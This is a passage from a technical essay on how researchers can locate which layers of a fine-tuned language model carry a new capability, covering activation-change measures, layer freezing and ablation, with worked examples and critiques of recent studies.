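The slope stayed positive in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and objective, and in 12 of those it kept at least half of its original value. In models where each layer's attention feeds its feed-forward network, as in the first section's equations, it stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations. In Pythia and CodeGen, where the two parts receive the same input in parallel, it stayed positive in three of eight. Billa reports two of eight, but that count omits a slope of 0.018 that another count in the same paper includes.

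The difference between the two designs did not replicate in larger models. For next-token prediction, equal steps reduced the slope from 0.219 to 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and raised it from 0.174 to 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B. Each figure comes from a single run.

For GPT-2, the Procrustes distance at the last layer was 1.12 in standard training and 1.13 with equal steps, so that layer moved about as far in both. The slope vanished because the distance at the shallowest depth rose from 0.10 to 1.07. Billa suspects that enlarging the tiny early updates mostly amplified noise. The control therefore produced a very different model, so its flat profile is weak evidence about what caused the steep profile in standard training.

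Billa interprets the slopes that survived as a sign of something in the network beyond the size of the updates. That may be right, but addition along the residual stream could also produce much of this pattern.

### Why late activations can differ most when all layers change equally

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a difference that arises early is still there later unless some layer cancels it. If fine-tuning changes the output of each of three consecutive layers by a vector of length 1, always in the same direction, the streams of the original and fine-tuned models differ by 1 after the first layer, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. On a graph of these differences, the third layer appears to have changed three times as much as the first, though all three changed equally. If the vectors are instead at right angles to each other, the differences still rise, from 1 to 1.41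 to 1.73.

In symbols, let $f_k$ be what layer $k$ adds in the base model and $f'_k$ what it adds in the fine-tuned model, and let $x_k$ and $x'_k$ be the inputs that the layer receives in each. If both models start from the same token vectors, the difference after layer $l$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{l} \left[ f'_k(x'_k) - f_k(x_k) \right]$$

The stream itself also grows with depth. If its length went from 10 to 20 to 30 while the difference went from 1 to 2 to 3, the relative difference would stay at 10%. CKA and Procrustes distance both remove overall size, so accumulation raises them only where the difference outgrows the stream. Accumulation could explain the slopes Billa measured, but nobody has shown how much of them it accounts for.

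In one of the standard conditions in the same experiments, activations changed in layers whose weights stayed fixed. Billa froze the lower half of BERT-base and trained the rest to fill in hidden words. Within the frozen half, the Procrustes distance was still 0.058 at the shallowest depth and rose to 0.090 at 40% of the depth. Presumably the token embedding table was still training, and the frozen layers passed its changes on.

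One can separate what a layer's new weights do from what its changed input does:

$$f'_k(x'_k) - f_k(x_k) = \underbrace{f'_k(x'_k) - f_k(x'_k)}_{\text{new weights}} + \underbrace{f_k(x'_k) - f_k(x_k)}_{\text{changed input}}$$

The researcher can measure how much of the change in a layer's output is due to its new weights by giving both versions of the layer the same input and subtracting the outputs. This takes little more work than CKA and shows much more directly which layers changed. The result depends somewhat on which model supplies the shared input, so it makes sense to try both.

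### Why the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect

Suppose that a layer's inputs have only two coordinates and that the second is zero for every problem in the test, as in $x = (3, 0)$. Compare two possible changes to its weights:

$$\Delta W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Delta W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Change A has a norm of 100, a thousand times B's norm of 0.1. But A acts only on the second coordinate, so it adds nothing to the output, while B adds 0.3. If later layers multiply that 0.3 by 20, it becomes 6, enough to move a logit difference from $-3$ to $+3$ and turn a wrong answer into a right one.

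Real inputs rarely avoid a direction completely, but they use some directions far more than others. The average squared effect of a weight change on a layer's output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \text{tr}\left(\Delta W \, C \, \Delta W^\top\right) \qquad \text{with } C = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

where $C$ records how strongly the test inputs use each direction. In the example this gives 0 for A and 0.09 for B. The formula corrects for unused directions, though not for what later layers do with the result. It also makes the answer specific to the test: change A might be exactly what the model needs to answer questions in French, if French text uses the second coordinate.

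There is some evidence that modest changes to inconspicuous weights matter. *The Path Not Taken* separates the weights that line up with a matrix's largest singular values from the rest. Reinforcement learning performed poorly when restricted to the first group, but training only small weights outside it closely tracked full training.

### Comparing change with importance

Li, Sen and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested random routes through networks) directly compared how much layers changed with how much the capability depended on them in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, on six datasets, two each for judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

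They measured change in several ways. For attention, they took the distribution of each head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) over earlier positions and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base version $p$ and the fine-tuned version $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

They averaged this over positions, inputs and heads to get one number per layer. They also computed CKA at each layer and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the network, which matches the usual pattern in Billa.

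To measure importance, they scored the edges of the fine-tuned model. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. They scored each edge with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would worsen if the edge carried its value from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotive words masked. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up their scores in each layer.

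To compare how concentrated the two profiles were, Li and colleagues turned each into shares $p_l$ of its total over the $L$ layers and calculated the normalised entropy:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l \log_2 p_l$$

The entropy is 1 for an even spread over all layers and 0 for a single layer. For importance, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 32-layer model, those values correspond to even spreads over 4 and 13 layers, respectively. The entropy of the attention changes was higher in every model and task, so importance appears to be more localised than change. But part of that gap comes from the method. The attention measure covers every head, while the importance measure sets every edge outside the top 400 to zero, which tends to make importance look more concentrated.

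A difference in entropy also can't show whether the layers that changed most are the important ones. Li and colleagues state that the size of the change is "only weakly correlated with causal relevance", but they report no correlation coefficient for this claim. The coefficients in their paper concern other matters, such as whether tasks that share important components interfere with each other. They base the claim on comparing the shapes of the two profiles in graphs. Both profiles have one number per layer, so they could easily have added a rank correlation for each model and dataset.

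Li and colleagues checked their importance estimates by actually replacing the values on the top 400 edges with values from the corrupted input, which lowered performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges lowered it by 44% to 67%. The top edges did more damage in all 12 combinations tested, by 13 to 38 percentage points, so the ranking is informative. But the damage from random edges is still surprisingly high. In another test, the researchers set every edge *outside* the top 400 to zero, and the models kept at least 90% of their performance. GPT-2 Small has more than 10,000 edges, so nearly all of a random 400 would be edges it could apparently do without. Perhaps corrupted values disrupt the later layers in a way that zeros don't, but the high damage from random edges leaves some doubt about how much of the measured importance belongs to the edges themselves.

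Even if the mismatch between change and importance is real, it doesn't show that the changes were unimportant for the gain. The importance score measures how much the fine-tuned model's performance on the task depends on each layer, including the performance the base model already had. If fine-tuning leaves the base model's existing mechanisms in place and makes small adjustments elsewhere, the important layers and the changed layers will differ, even if the adjustments produce the whole gain. For example, layer 2 of the invented model is essential but hardly changed.

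This matters more in some of the cases Li and colleagues studied than in others. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, by about 6% of its original value. About 94% of the final score was there before fine-tuning, so an importance score for the task mostly reflects old abilities. GPT-2 Small's score on SQuAD, another question-answering set, rose by 535%, so about 84% of its final score was new. If the mismatch between change and importance arises because fine-tuned models reuse components they already had, the two should match better in cases like GPT-2 on SQuAD. Li and colleagues don't make that comparison. They also don't compute importance scores in the base models, which would show directly which components were important before fine-tuning.

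### Using the measurements to choose candidates

Measurements of change support one firm conclusion, which is that if a layer's weights are exactly the same in both models, none of the gain comes from changes to that layer's weights. This rules out many layers if the developer put adapters in only a few, but it usually rules out none after full fine-tuning.

Otherwise, the measurements can only suggest which layers to test first, and their suggestions aren't always good. Billa trained adapters either in the layers whose activations had changed most or in the same number of random layers, with equal numbers of trainable weights. On BERT-base, adapters in the most-changed layers did worse at filling in hidden words, with a loss of 2.440 against 2.305 for random layers (lower is better). On Mamba, which isn't a transformer, they did better in five of six comparisons, but the losses for next-token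 prediction were almost equal, at 1.178 and 1.180. Adapters of the same total size spread across every layer usually beat both. The experiment tests where training helps, not which changes produced the gain, but it is a reason not to rely on activation change to pick layers.

Testing fewer layers still lowers the threshold for significance. In the invented example, the loss from restoring layer 14 was 2.9 standard errors, short of the 3.2 needed in a search through all 32 layers. If the researcher had picked the six layers with the largest relative weight change before seeing any scores, and layer 14 was among them, the threshold would have been about 2.6 and the same loss would have been significant. Adding three layers that changed little, to check whether the selection missed something, would have raised the threshold only to about 2.8.

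## Freezing layers and training only some of them

Comparing the weights or activations of two finished models shows what changed, but not whether fine-tuning could have produced the capability without those changes. A researcher can test this by repeating the fine-tuning with some layers frozen at their base weights. This gives causal evidence, but about restricted training rather than ordinary fine-tuning.

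### The two designs

Let $B$ be the block of layers under study. Both designs start from the base model. One trains everything except $B$, and the other trains only $B$. The recovery fractions of the resulting models are $R_{\text{without}}(B)$ and $R_{\text{only}}(B)$, respectively.

A frozen layer still computes its output and passes gradients back to the layers before it, so earlier layers can learn even when later ones are frozen.

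Suppose that fine-tuning the invented 32-layer model with its middle layers (11 to 21) frozen gives 66%, and training only those layers gives 67%. With a base score of 40% and a gain of 30 points, $R_{\text{without}} = 26/30 \approx 0.87$ and $R_{\text{only}} = 27/30 = 0.90$. A researcher might conclude from the first experiment alone that the middle layers hardly matter, or from the second alone that they contain nearly the whole capability.

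The two results are compatible because the first experiment tests whether the other 21 layers can learn the skill, and the second tests whether the middle 11 can. In this model, both groups can. We can't tell from either result how much each group contributed in the original run, when all 32 layers were free to change.

| | Training only the block gives most of the gain | Training only the block gives little of it |
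|---|---|---|
| **Training everything else gives most of the gain** | Either part of the network can learn the skill | The block is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the skill |
| **Training everything else gives little of it** | The block is necessary and sufficient for learning the skill | Learning the skill takes the block and other layers together |

### Compensation during training

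The free layers can take over work that the frozen ones would have done. A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Let its output be $y = 3a + b$, with both weights at 0 in the base model, and let training push $y$ towards 1. If the error is $e = 1 - y$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, each step of gradient descent on $e^2/2$ makes the updates

$$a \leftarrow a + 3\eta e \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta e$$

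The first weight always moves three times as far as the second, so training ends at $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. The first weight then supplies 0.9 of the output and the second 0.1. If the researcher freezes $a$ at 0, training continues until $b = 1$. The network recovers fully, and $b$ now supplies all of the output, although it supplied only a tenth when both weights were trained.

Resetting $a$ to 0 after ordinary training would have lowered the output from 1 to 0.1. So a network may learn a capability fully with one part frozen, even when reverting that part after ordinary training would remove nearly all of the capability.

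A failure to learn with the block frozen is more informative about the ordinary run than a success is. Restoring the block's base weights in the fully fine-tuned model produces a network that training with the block frozen could in principle have found. If careful attempts with the block frozen never achieve the gain, the reverted model probably lacks it too, although training can miss a solution that exists.

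### Making the runs comparable

In the same two-weight model, freezing one weight slows training at a given learning rate. When both weights train, each step multiplies the error by $1 - 10\eta$. When only $b$ trains, each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the error after 20 steps is about one millionth of its starting value in the first case and 0.36 of it in the second. Someone who stopped there would report a recovery of 0.64 and wrongly conclude that $b$ can't learn the whole task. Training for 90 steps, or using a learning rate of 0.5, would have raised the recovery above 0.99.

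Each condition needs its own learning rate, chosen on problems that aren't in the final test. The learning rate for full fine-tuning needs as much tuning as those for the restricted runs, or a restricted run may beat full fine-tuning only because the full run used a poor rate. All runs should have the same number of training steps, and plotting their scores over time can show whether they have levelled off.

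All runs should start from the same weights and use the same examples in the same order. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so experimenters can match only the problems and the number of answers per problem. Weights outside the layers, such as the token embedding table, should either train in every run or stay frozen in every run.

The number of trainable weights is harder to equalise. The three blocks in the running example are about the same size, but training only the middle block leaves 11 layers trainable, while freezing only that block leaves 21. With adapters, the total can be kept constant by using wider adapters when fewer layers are trained. Adapters of width 23 in 11 layers have about as many weights as adapters of width 8 in all 32, but they allow a more complex correction to each layer. Since width and total can't both be equal, it is safest to run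 one version with equal widths and another with equal totals. Random sets of 11 layers are a useful control here too.

Results vary by chance between runs, so each condition needs several random seeds. With the network divided into three blocks, there are seven conditions: training only one block (three), freezing only one block (three), and full fine-tuning. Using three seeds for each takes 21 runs, before any tuning of learning rates. Training each of 32 layers alone with three seeds would take 96 runs, which is a good reason to start with blocks.

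A last check is to compare the frozen weights with the base weights after training. Some code freezes a layer by setting its gradients to zero, but weight decay or leftover momentum can still change the weights with some optimisers.

### Training one layer at a time

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, applied the second design to single layers, training them one at a time with reinforcement learning. (This is a different group from the one that wrote the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.) They define a layer's contribution as the fraction of the improvement from full training that the layer recovers when trained alone, which is $R_{\text{only}}$ for a block of one layer.

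The study covers seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, on tasks that include mathematics, programming and making decisions as an agent. It trains them with GRPO, which rewards an answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same problem, and with two related algorithms, Dr. GRPO and GiGPO. Zhang and colleagues found that training one layer could recover most of the gain from full training, and sometimes exceed it. The best layers were in the middle of the network, and those near the input and output contributed substantially less. Layer rankings were strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, model families and algorithms.

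This result is striking, and useful to anyone who wants to train fewer weights. But Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the gains are "highly concentrated" in a few layers, which doesn't follow from their measure. It shows how much of the gain each layer can recover when trained alone, and these amounts don't have to add up to 100%. In the first section's invented table, training layers 2, 8, 14 and 30 separately raised the base score by 6, 17, 12 and 3 points. These add up to 38 points, or 127% of the 30-point gain, before counting the other 28 layers. If ten layers each recovered 80% of the gain, the total would be 800%, so they couldn't each account for 80% of the gain when all layers are trained together.

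A sharp peak in the profile still shows that some layers are worse places to train than others. If one layer trained alone recovers 90% of the gain and another recovers 10%, the second is clearly worse. But to support a claim that the capability is concentrated in the best layer, one would at least have to freeze that layer, train all the others and see whether the gain disappears. The gain will probably remain if several layers can each learn the skill alone.

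The ranking is unlikely to be due to luck because it is similar across tasks. If the scores differed only by noise, a different layer would tend to come first each time. But, as with the maps of changed weights, this agreement also means that the ranking may reflect the network more than any particular skill. The two model families are successive generations from one developer, Alibaba, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to other designs.

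Other restricted forms of training also reproduce the gain. Mukherjee and colleagues matched full training by updating a sparse set of weights spread over all the layers. Ren (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, only deleted weights, meaning set them to zero. The method learns which weights to delete from the gate projection, a matrix in each layer's feed-forward network that controls how strongly the network's units respond. Deleting fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights matched full fine-tuning at scale in reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation.

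Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't delete weights, so it can't have produced its gain through these deletions. They only show another place where training could have put the gain, and the same may be true of a single middle layer. Models with equal scores on the new task can also differ on other tasks. Ren found that, after reinforcement learning, the models with deleted weights kept nearly their base accuracy on earlier tasks, while full fine-tuning, LoRA and random sparse fine-tuning lost up to 5.4 points.

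### Large changes at the end, better training in the middle

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but there is similar evidence for supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues, whose weight measurements pointed to the last layers, found that the activations also changed most there. In OLMo2-32B, the CKA similarity between the base and fine-tuned models stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network and by more than 12 at the end.

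Zhao and colleagues also read the next token directly from the output of each layer. On MMLU, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers of this model and then rose above 60% within the last 14. They connect this rise with the emergence of task adaptation, but it is weak evidence for that, because any language model has to prepare its next token by the last layer, whether or not it has been fine-tuned.

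Training adapters in selected fifths of the network gave a different ranking. The total number of trainable weights stayed nearly constant, and the models were tested on GSM8K. The table gives the best selection for the three larger models, with the fifths numbered from the input.

| Model | Fifths with adapters | Accuracy | Accuracy with adapters in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | Second | 37.5% | 28% |
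| OLMo2-13B | Second, third and fourth | 30% | 27% |
| OLMo2-32B | Second and third | 32% | 29% |

Adapters in only the first fifth of the layers gave 22% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 25% for the largest. The inner layers seem to be a better place to train, but the best selection differs in each row, and each was the best of several on the same test, so some of the 3-point advantages could be luck. The 9.5-point advantage for OLMo2-7B is harder to attribute to luck.

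It is somewhat surprising that training fewer layers works better. Adapters in every layer can reproduce any solution that uses only the middle layers, provided they are as wide, because the other adapters can stay at zero. If they still score lower, training missed a better solution that was available. An unsuitable learning rate, overfitting, or damage to older abilities could cause this. The widths may also have differed here, since an equal total number of parameters allows wider adapters in fewer layers. None of these explanations requires the capability to be in the middle layers after ordinary training.

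Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that training the middle layers does less damage. To check what OLMo2-13B had retained, they measured its perplexity on two sets of instructions. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the text. On one set, perplexity was 14.54 after training middle layers, 14.65 after training the last fifth and 14.70 after training every layer. The other set gave the same order. The differences are only about 1%, so they are consistent with the explanation but only weak evidence for it.

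Their results from dividing the network more finely don't quite match the recommendation they draw from them. When they trained one tenth of OLMo2-13B at a time on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first tenth to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. They describe the region between 20% and 80% of the depth as a broad plateau, but in this experiment the plateau ends at about 60%. Training the seventh tenth did no better than training the first, and the eighth scored only 42.2%.

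The layer exchanges in the same paper had tiny effects and can't show where the gain is either. They used publicly released instruction-following models, while the adapter experiments were new training runs, so the two sets of results concern different fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exchanging late layers does harm because those layers depend closely on their neighbours. If so, the exchanges partly measure how well layers from two models fit together rather than which layers contain the new skill.

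### The best layers depend on the task

Training the middle layers doesn't always work best. In the *DiaBlo* test on Llama3-8B, training only the first quarter of the layers gave the best GSM8K result, slightly ahead of the second quarter. Differences in the model, training method or learning rate could each explain the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea that the best layers to train depend on how the new data differ from the old. They found that training a well-chosen subset of layers could match or beat training all of them. When the new data were corrupted images, training the first few layers worked best. That makes sense if the later layers can work as before once the early ones adjust for the corruption.

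Developers may also use the pattern of weight changes to choose which layers to freeze, often hoping to protect old abilities. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using 20 checkpoints saved during each kind of training. Both changed the query and key weights, which determine how much weight attention gives each token, more than other weights. Supervised fine-tuning made much larger changes overall, and the difference was largest in the middle layers, which earlier research had linked to remembering facts. GRPO improved performance less but better preserved abilities outside the training domain.

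These observations make the middle layers a reasonable candidate for freezing during supervised fine-tuning. The larger changes there could be a cause of the lost abilities, or supervised fine-tuning could produce both separately. A freezing experiment can help distinguish these possibilities if it includes scores on both the old tasks and the new one, since a model that learns nothing also keeps its old abilities. The results for Zhao and colleagues' adapters also suggest that freezing the middle layers could make the model learn the new task less well, since those were the layers that learned best.

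### A test of layers chosen from their changes

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) measured which layers differed between two models, then froze those layers to test whether they mattered. They studied encoders, which read text in both directions, turn it into vectors for tasks such as classification, and usually train by predicting hidden words. They found that a French encoder adapted better to medical text if it first trained on 10 billion tokens by predicting each next word from the words before it, then returned to predicting hidden words for another billion. They call the first phase a detour.

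After the detour, the 22-layer model averaged an F1 score of 61.6% on eight medical tasks. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A comparison model that filled in hidden words throughout training, with the same data and amount of computing, averaged 58.9%. The gain being studied is the 2.7-point difference between these two ways of training, so the comparison model replaces the base model in the recovery fraction.

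To find the layers the detour had affected, they computed the CKA difference between the two models at each layer and divided it by the difference between two comparison models trained with different random seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and near 1 in the rest. The later layers also differed a lot between the two models, but hardly more than between two runs of the same training. This control would improve most maps of change, including those in the previous section.

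The freezing runs gave these results:

| Training | Average F1 | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words throughout | 58.9% | 0 |
| Detour, all layers free | 61.6% | 1 |
| Detour, layers 0 to 7 frozen during next-word prediction | 59.3% | 0.15 |
| Detour, layers 8 to 14 frozen during next-word prediction | 61.2% | 0.85 |
| Detour, layers 0 to 7 frozen during the return to hidden words | 61.2% | 0.85 |

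Freezing the early layers during the detour removed most of the gain, and training the other 14 layers did not make up for it. Every run used the same peak learning rate, so those layers might have compensated more at a different rate. But freezing layers 8 to 14 at the same rate removed little of the gain, which suggests that the drop depended on which layers were frozen and not just on how many.

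Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that the benefit requires changes to the early layers but not to the middle layers. They didn't freeze layers 15 to 21, so changes to those layers might also be necessary. They also didn't train the early layers alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether changes to the early layers are sufficient.

They also say that freezing the early layers eliminates the benefit, partly because the resulting 59.3% did not differ significantly from the comparison model's 58.9% ($p = 0.25$). A difference at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time if the two were equal, but that doesn't show that they are equal. If the test was two-sided and the errors roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about $-0.3$ to $1.1$ points, so the model with frozen early layers could have kept as much as 40% of the gain.

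To show that the benefit is practically gone, one would have to state in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 0.3 points, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. To support the claim that early layers matter more than middle ones, it would be better to test the 1.9-point difference between the two frozen models directly than to compare each model separately with the references. The nine seeds behind each score also appear to vary only the final training on the medical tasks, not the long run in which the layers were frozen or free, so chance differences between long runs could be larger than the test allows for.

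They then tried to transfer the finished detour model's benefit to the finished comparison model by copying blocks of layers across. On one classification task, with a simple linear readout and three seeds, the comparison model scored 32.8% and the detour model 39.9%. Copying the early layers gave 31.9%, slightly worse than copying nothing. Copying the middle layers gave 35.3%, which closed 35% of the gap, and copying the late layers gave 32.4%.

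Copying the early layers, which had to change during training, brought no benefit, while copying the middle layers, which hardly needed to change, brought the most. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the early layers' failure to a mismatch with the comparison model's later layers, which had adapted to different early layers during their own training. The 0.9-point drop may be noise, and a single task with a linear readout is a much narrower test than the eight tasks used for freezing. Still, if the early layers had contained the benefit in a form that worked by itself, copying them should have raised the score.

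## Removing a layer from the finished model

Ablation directly tests whether the finished network relies on a layer. The researcher removes the layer's contribution and repeats the test without further training. Freezing doesn't test this, because it shows only what a network can learn while the layer keeps its base weights.

### What to put in the layer's place

A layer adds a vector to the residual stream $x$. Ablation replaces that vector with another one, $v$:

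$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + v$$

The usual choices for $v$ are zero, the layer's average output over many texts, and its output on a different input. Choosing zero is the same as skipping the layer. (Setting the whole stream to zero would be far more destructive, because it would also erase the work of every earlier layer.)

Besides removing information about the problem, skipping a layer can remove a part of its output that is nearly the same for every input and that later layers depend on. Skipping also changes the length of the residual stream vector. Each later layer rescales its input to a standard size, so if the vector gets shorter, everything left in it is amplified. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head did most to support the right answer. Replacing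 the head's output with zero caused amplification on all of these tokens, compared with 98.75% when they used its average output and 90.66% when they used its output from other text. With another head in that layer, zeroing sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not replacing outputs with zero or holding the rescaling at its original value.

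Replacing a layer's output with its average keeps the constant part of the output and removes what varies with the input. The result depends on which texts the researcher averages over. An average over mathematics problems may preserve a signal that the text is a mathematics problem, while an average over general text would mostly remove it. The average can also be a vector that no real text produces.

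Replacing a layer's output with its output on another input keeps the values realistic, but it brings in information about the wrong problem. If the other problem concerns seven apples, later layers may calculate with a seven that doesn't belong in this one. The score then falls partly because of the false information, and the size of the drop depends on which input supplied it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used outputs from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found substantial variation between them.

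Zero can also carry false information. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a$ on a true statement and $a'$ on a matching false one, with midpoint $m$. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place any replacement value $v$ on a scale equivalent to

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and $-1$ gives it the activation for the false statement. If the activations are 5 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -1.5$, a stronger "false" signal than the false statement produces. If they are 2 and $-2$, zero gives $\lambda = 0$, which removes the signal. A layer contains thousands of neurons, so skipping it probably removes the signal in some and produces an exaggerated "false" signal in others.

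One control is to disturb the layer's output by the same amount as removing the layer would, but in a way unrelated to what the layer computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for an image model, using disturbances that match the ablation's size and position. If they lower the score as much as the ablation does, the drop in score provides little information about the layer's content.

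If the model writes out its answers, the researcher also has to choose when to remove the layer. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026; a different group from the two Zhang groups above) skip a layer either throughout or only while the model reads the prompt. The second version can show whether the layer's processing of the prompt still matters once the model is writing. They also subtract a layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer to test whether that layer uses it.

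These choices can greatly change the result. In the first section's invented table, the fine-tuned model scored 55% without layer 14. If that score came from replacing the layer's output with its average on mathematics problems, skipping the layer might instead give 20%. Both scores would be correct, so anyone reporting a result "without layer 14" has to name the ablation.

### Running the same ablation on the base model

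Someone who skipped layer 14 only in the fine-tuned model would see its score fall from 70% to 20%, and might conclude that fine-tuning had put the skill there. But the base model could already have needed layer 14 just as much. The fall shows what the finished model needs, including everything it needed before fine-tuning, so the researcher has to run the same ablation on the base model. These are the invented results:

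| Model | Intact | Layer 14 skipped | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 12% | 28 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | 70% | 20% | 50 | 71% |

The two models lose almost the same share of their scores without layer 14, so by that measure the fine-tuned model probably inherited its dependence on the layer. In points, however, the fine-tuned model loses nearly twice as much, which suggests that fine-tuning made layer 14 more important. Fine-tuning adds 30 points when layer 14 is present but only 8 when it is removed.

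The share of the score lost is a better scale than points lost for the question of inheritance. A model that scores 40% can't lose 50 points, so comparing points lost tends to make the higher-scoring model look more dependent on any important layer. If fine-tuning adds new solutions that need layer 14 as often as the old ones did, the share lost stays the same while the points lost grow with the score.

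The difference in points is still informative. Suppose again that the fine-tuned model solves the base model's 40 problems and 30 new ones, and that the old solutions need layer 14 as often as before. Then 28 of the 50 problems lost by removing the layer are old and 22 are new, so most of the gain needs a working layer 14. But the new solutions need it about as often as the old ones (73% versus 70%), and a layer can be needed for new solutions even if fine-tuning didn't change it. Restoring the layer's base weights instead of removing it, as in the next section, tests whether its changes matter.

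Shares have problems of their own. On a multiple-choice test, a model can keep part of its score by guessing. *Refit the Probe* corrects for this by dividing the loss by the distance between the intact score and chance:

$$\text{corrected loss} = \frac{\text{intact} - \text{ablated}}{\text{intact} - \text{chance}}$$

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the formula to removing single directions from the activations, but it also works for removing layers. On questions with four options, chance accuracy is 25%. If skipping a layer took the base model from 40% to 30% and the fine-tuned model from 70% to 40%, the uncorrected losses would be 25% and 43%, but the corrected loss would be 67% of the accuracy above chance for both.

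Another common scale, the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, gives losses of 1.6 for the base model and 2.2 for the fine-tuned model in the layer 14 example, which again suggests increased dependence. The scores are also noisy. With 100 problems and independent errors, the fine-tuned model could keep anywhere from about half to about twice the share of its score that the base model keeps, so the closeness of 70% and 71% doesn't show that the two models depend on the layer equally.

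As with the recovery fraction, it helps to count old and new problems separately. If the fine-tuned model without layer 14 solves 12 old problems and 8 new ones, it keeps 30% of the old and 27% of the new. If it solves 20 old problems and no new ones, its overall score is still 20%, but the new solutions depend on layer 14 much more than the old ones do. However, the new problems are probably harder, and any damage to the network might affect them first. Skipping other layers would show whether the model loses the new solutions just as easily without those layers.

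The unrelated task, spelling, is used to check whether skipping the layer damages the model in general. If skipping layer 14 lowers the spelling score from 80% to 76% in both models, the layer matters much more for mathematics than for spelling. If it lowers the score to 24%, a relative loss of 70%, the ablation has probably caused general damage.

### Layers that matter for mathematics before and after fine-tuning

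Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, made this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each family, they tested the base model and three models trained from it: one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's answers, and one trained by reinforcement learning. They set all the attention and feed-forward weights of one layer to zero, which in these architectures amounts to skipping the layer, and repeated this for every layer. They tested the models on 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K, 500 harder problems from MATH500, and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

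Removing any one of a few layers sharply reduced accuracy on mathematics, by as much as 80%. The sharpest drop came at layer 23 in the Qwen models and at layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models. The drops came at the same layers in the base models and their descendants, on both mathematics tests, and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. On TriviaQA, the largest drops from removing a single layer were only 10% to 30%, compared with 60% to 80% for the critical layers on mathematics. Without their very first layers, the models could no longer write coherent text.

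This is good evidence that these layers were important before fine-tuning and stayed important after it, especially because the pattern held across three kinds of training. Someone who had ablated layers only in the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen could easily have wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning created a "mathematics layer" at layer 23.

Nepal and colleagues go further and conclude that post-training strengthens an existing structure instead of creating new reasoning layers. The stable drops show that the models kept depending on the same layers, but they don't show where training made its useful changes. For example, the gain could come from changes in layer 5 that give layer 23 better input. The size of each drop is harder to compare between models than its position because the Llama versions received different prompts.

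The comparison with TriviaQA supports a special role for the critical layers in mathematics, but answer length could explain part of the difference. If skipping a layer spoils one token in 200 and any spoiled token ruins the answer, a 5-token answer would survive 97.5% of the time, but a 200-token solution would survive only 37% of the time. The same layer would then seem critical for mathematics and minor for trivia. A fairer control would be an unrelated task with long answers in which one mistake also ruins the result. The conference abstract of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* describes the drops in factual recall as "relatively smaller", which is more cautious than the earlier claim that factual recall has no critical layers.

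The sample answers also raise the possibility that the critical layers support exact arithmetic more than reasoning in general, though only two answers suggest this. Both are for a problem that says Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours 120 pages will take. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model set up the calculation correctly but computed 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama base model also had a sound plan, but it computed 20/8 minutes per page as 4 minutes and later computed 480/60 as 96.

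### Compensation within a single run

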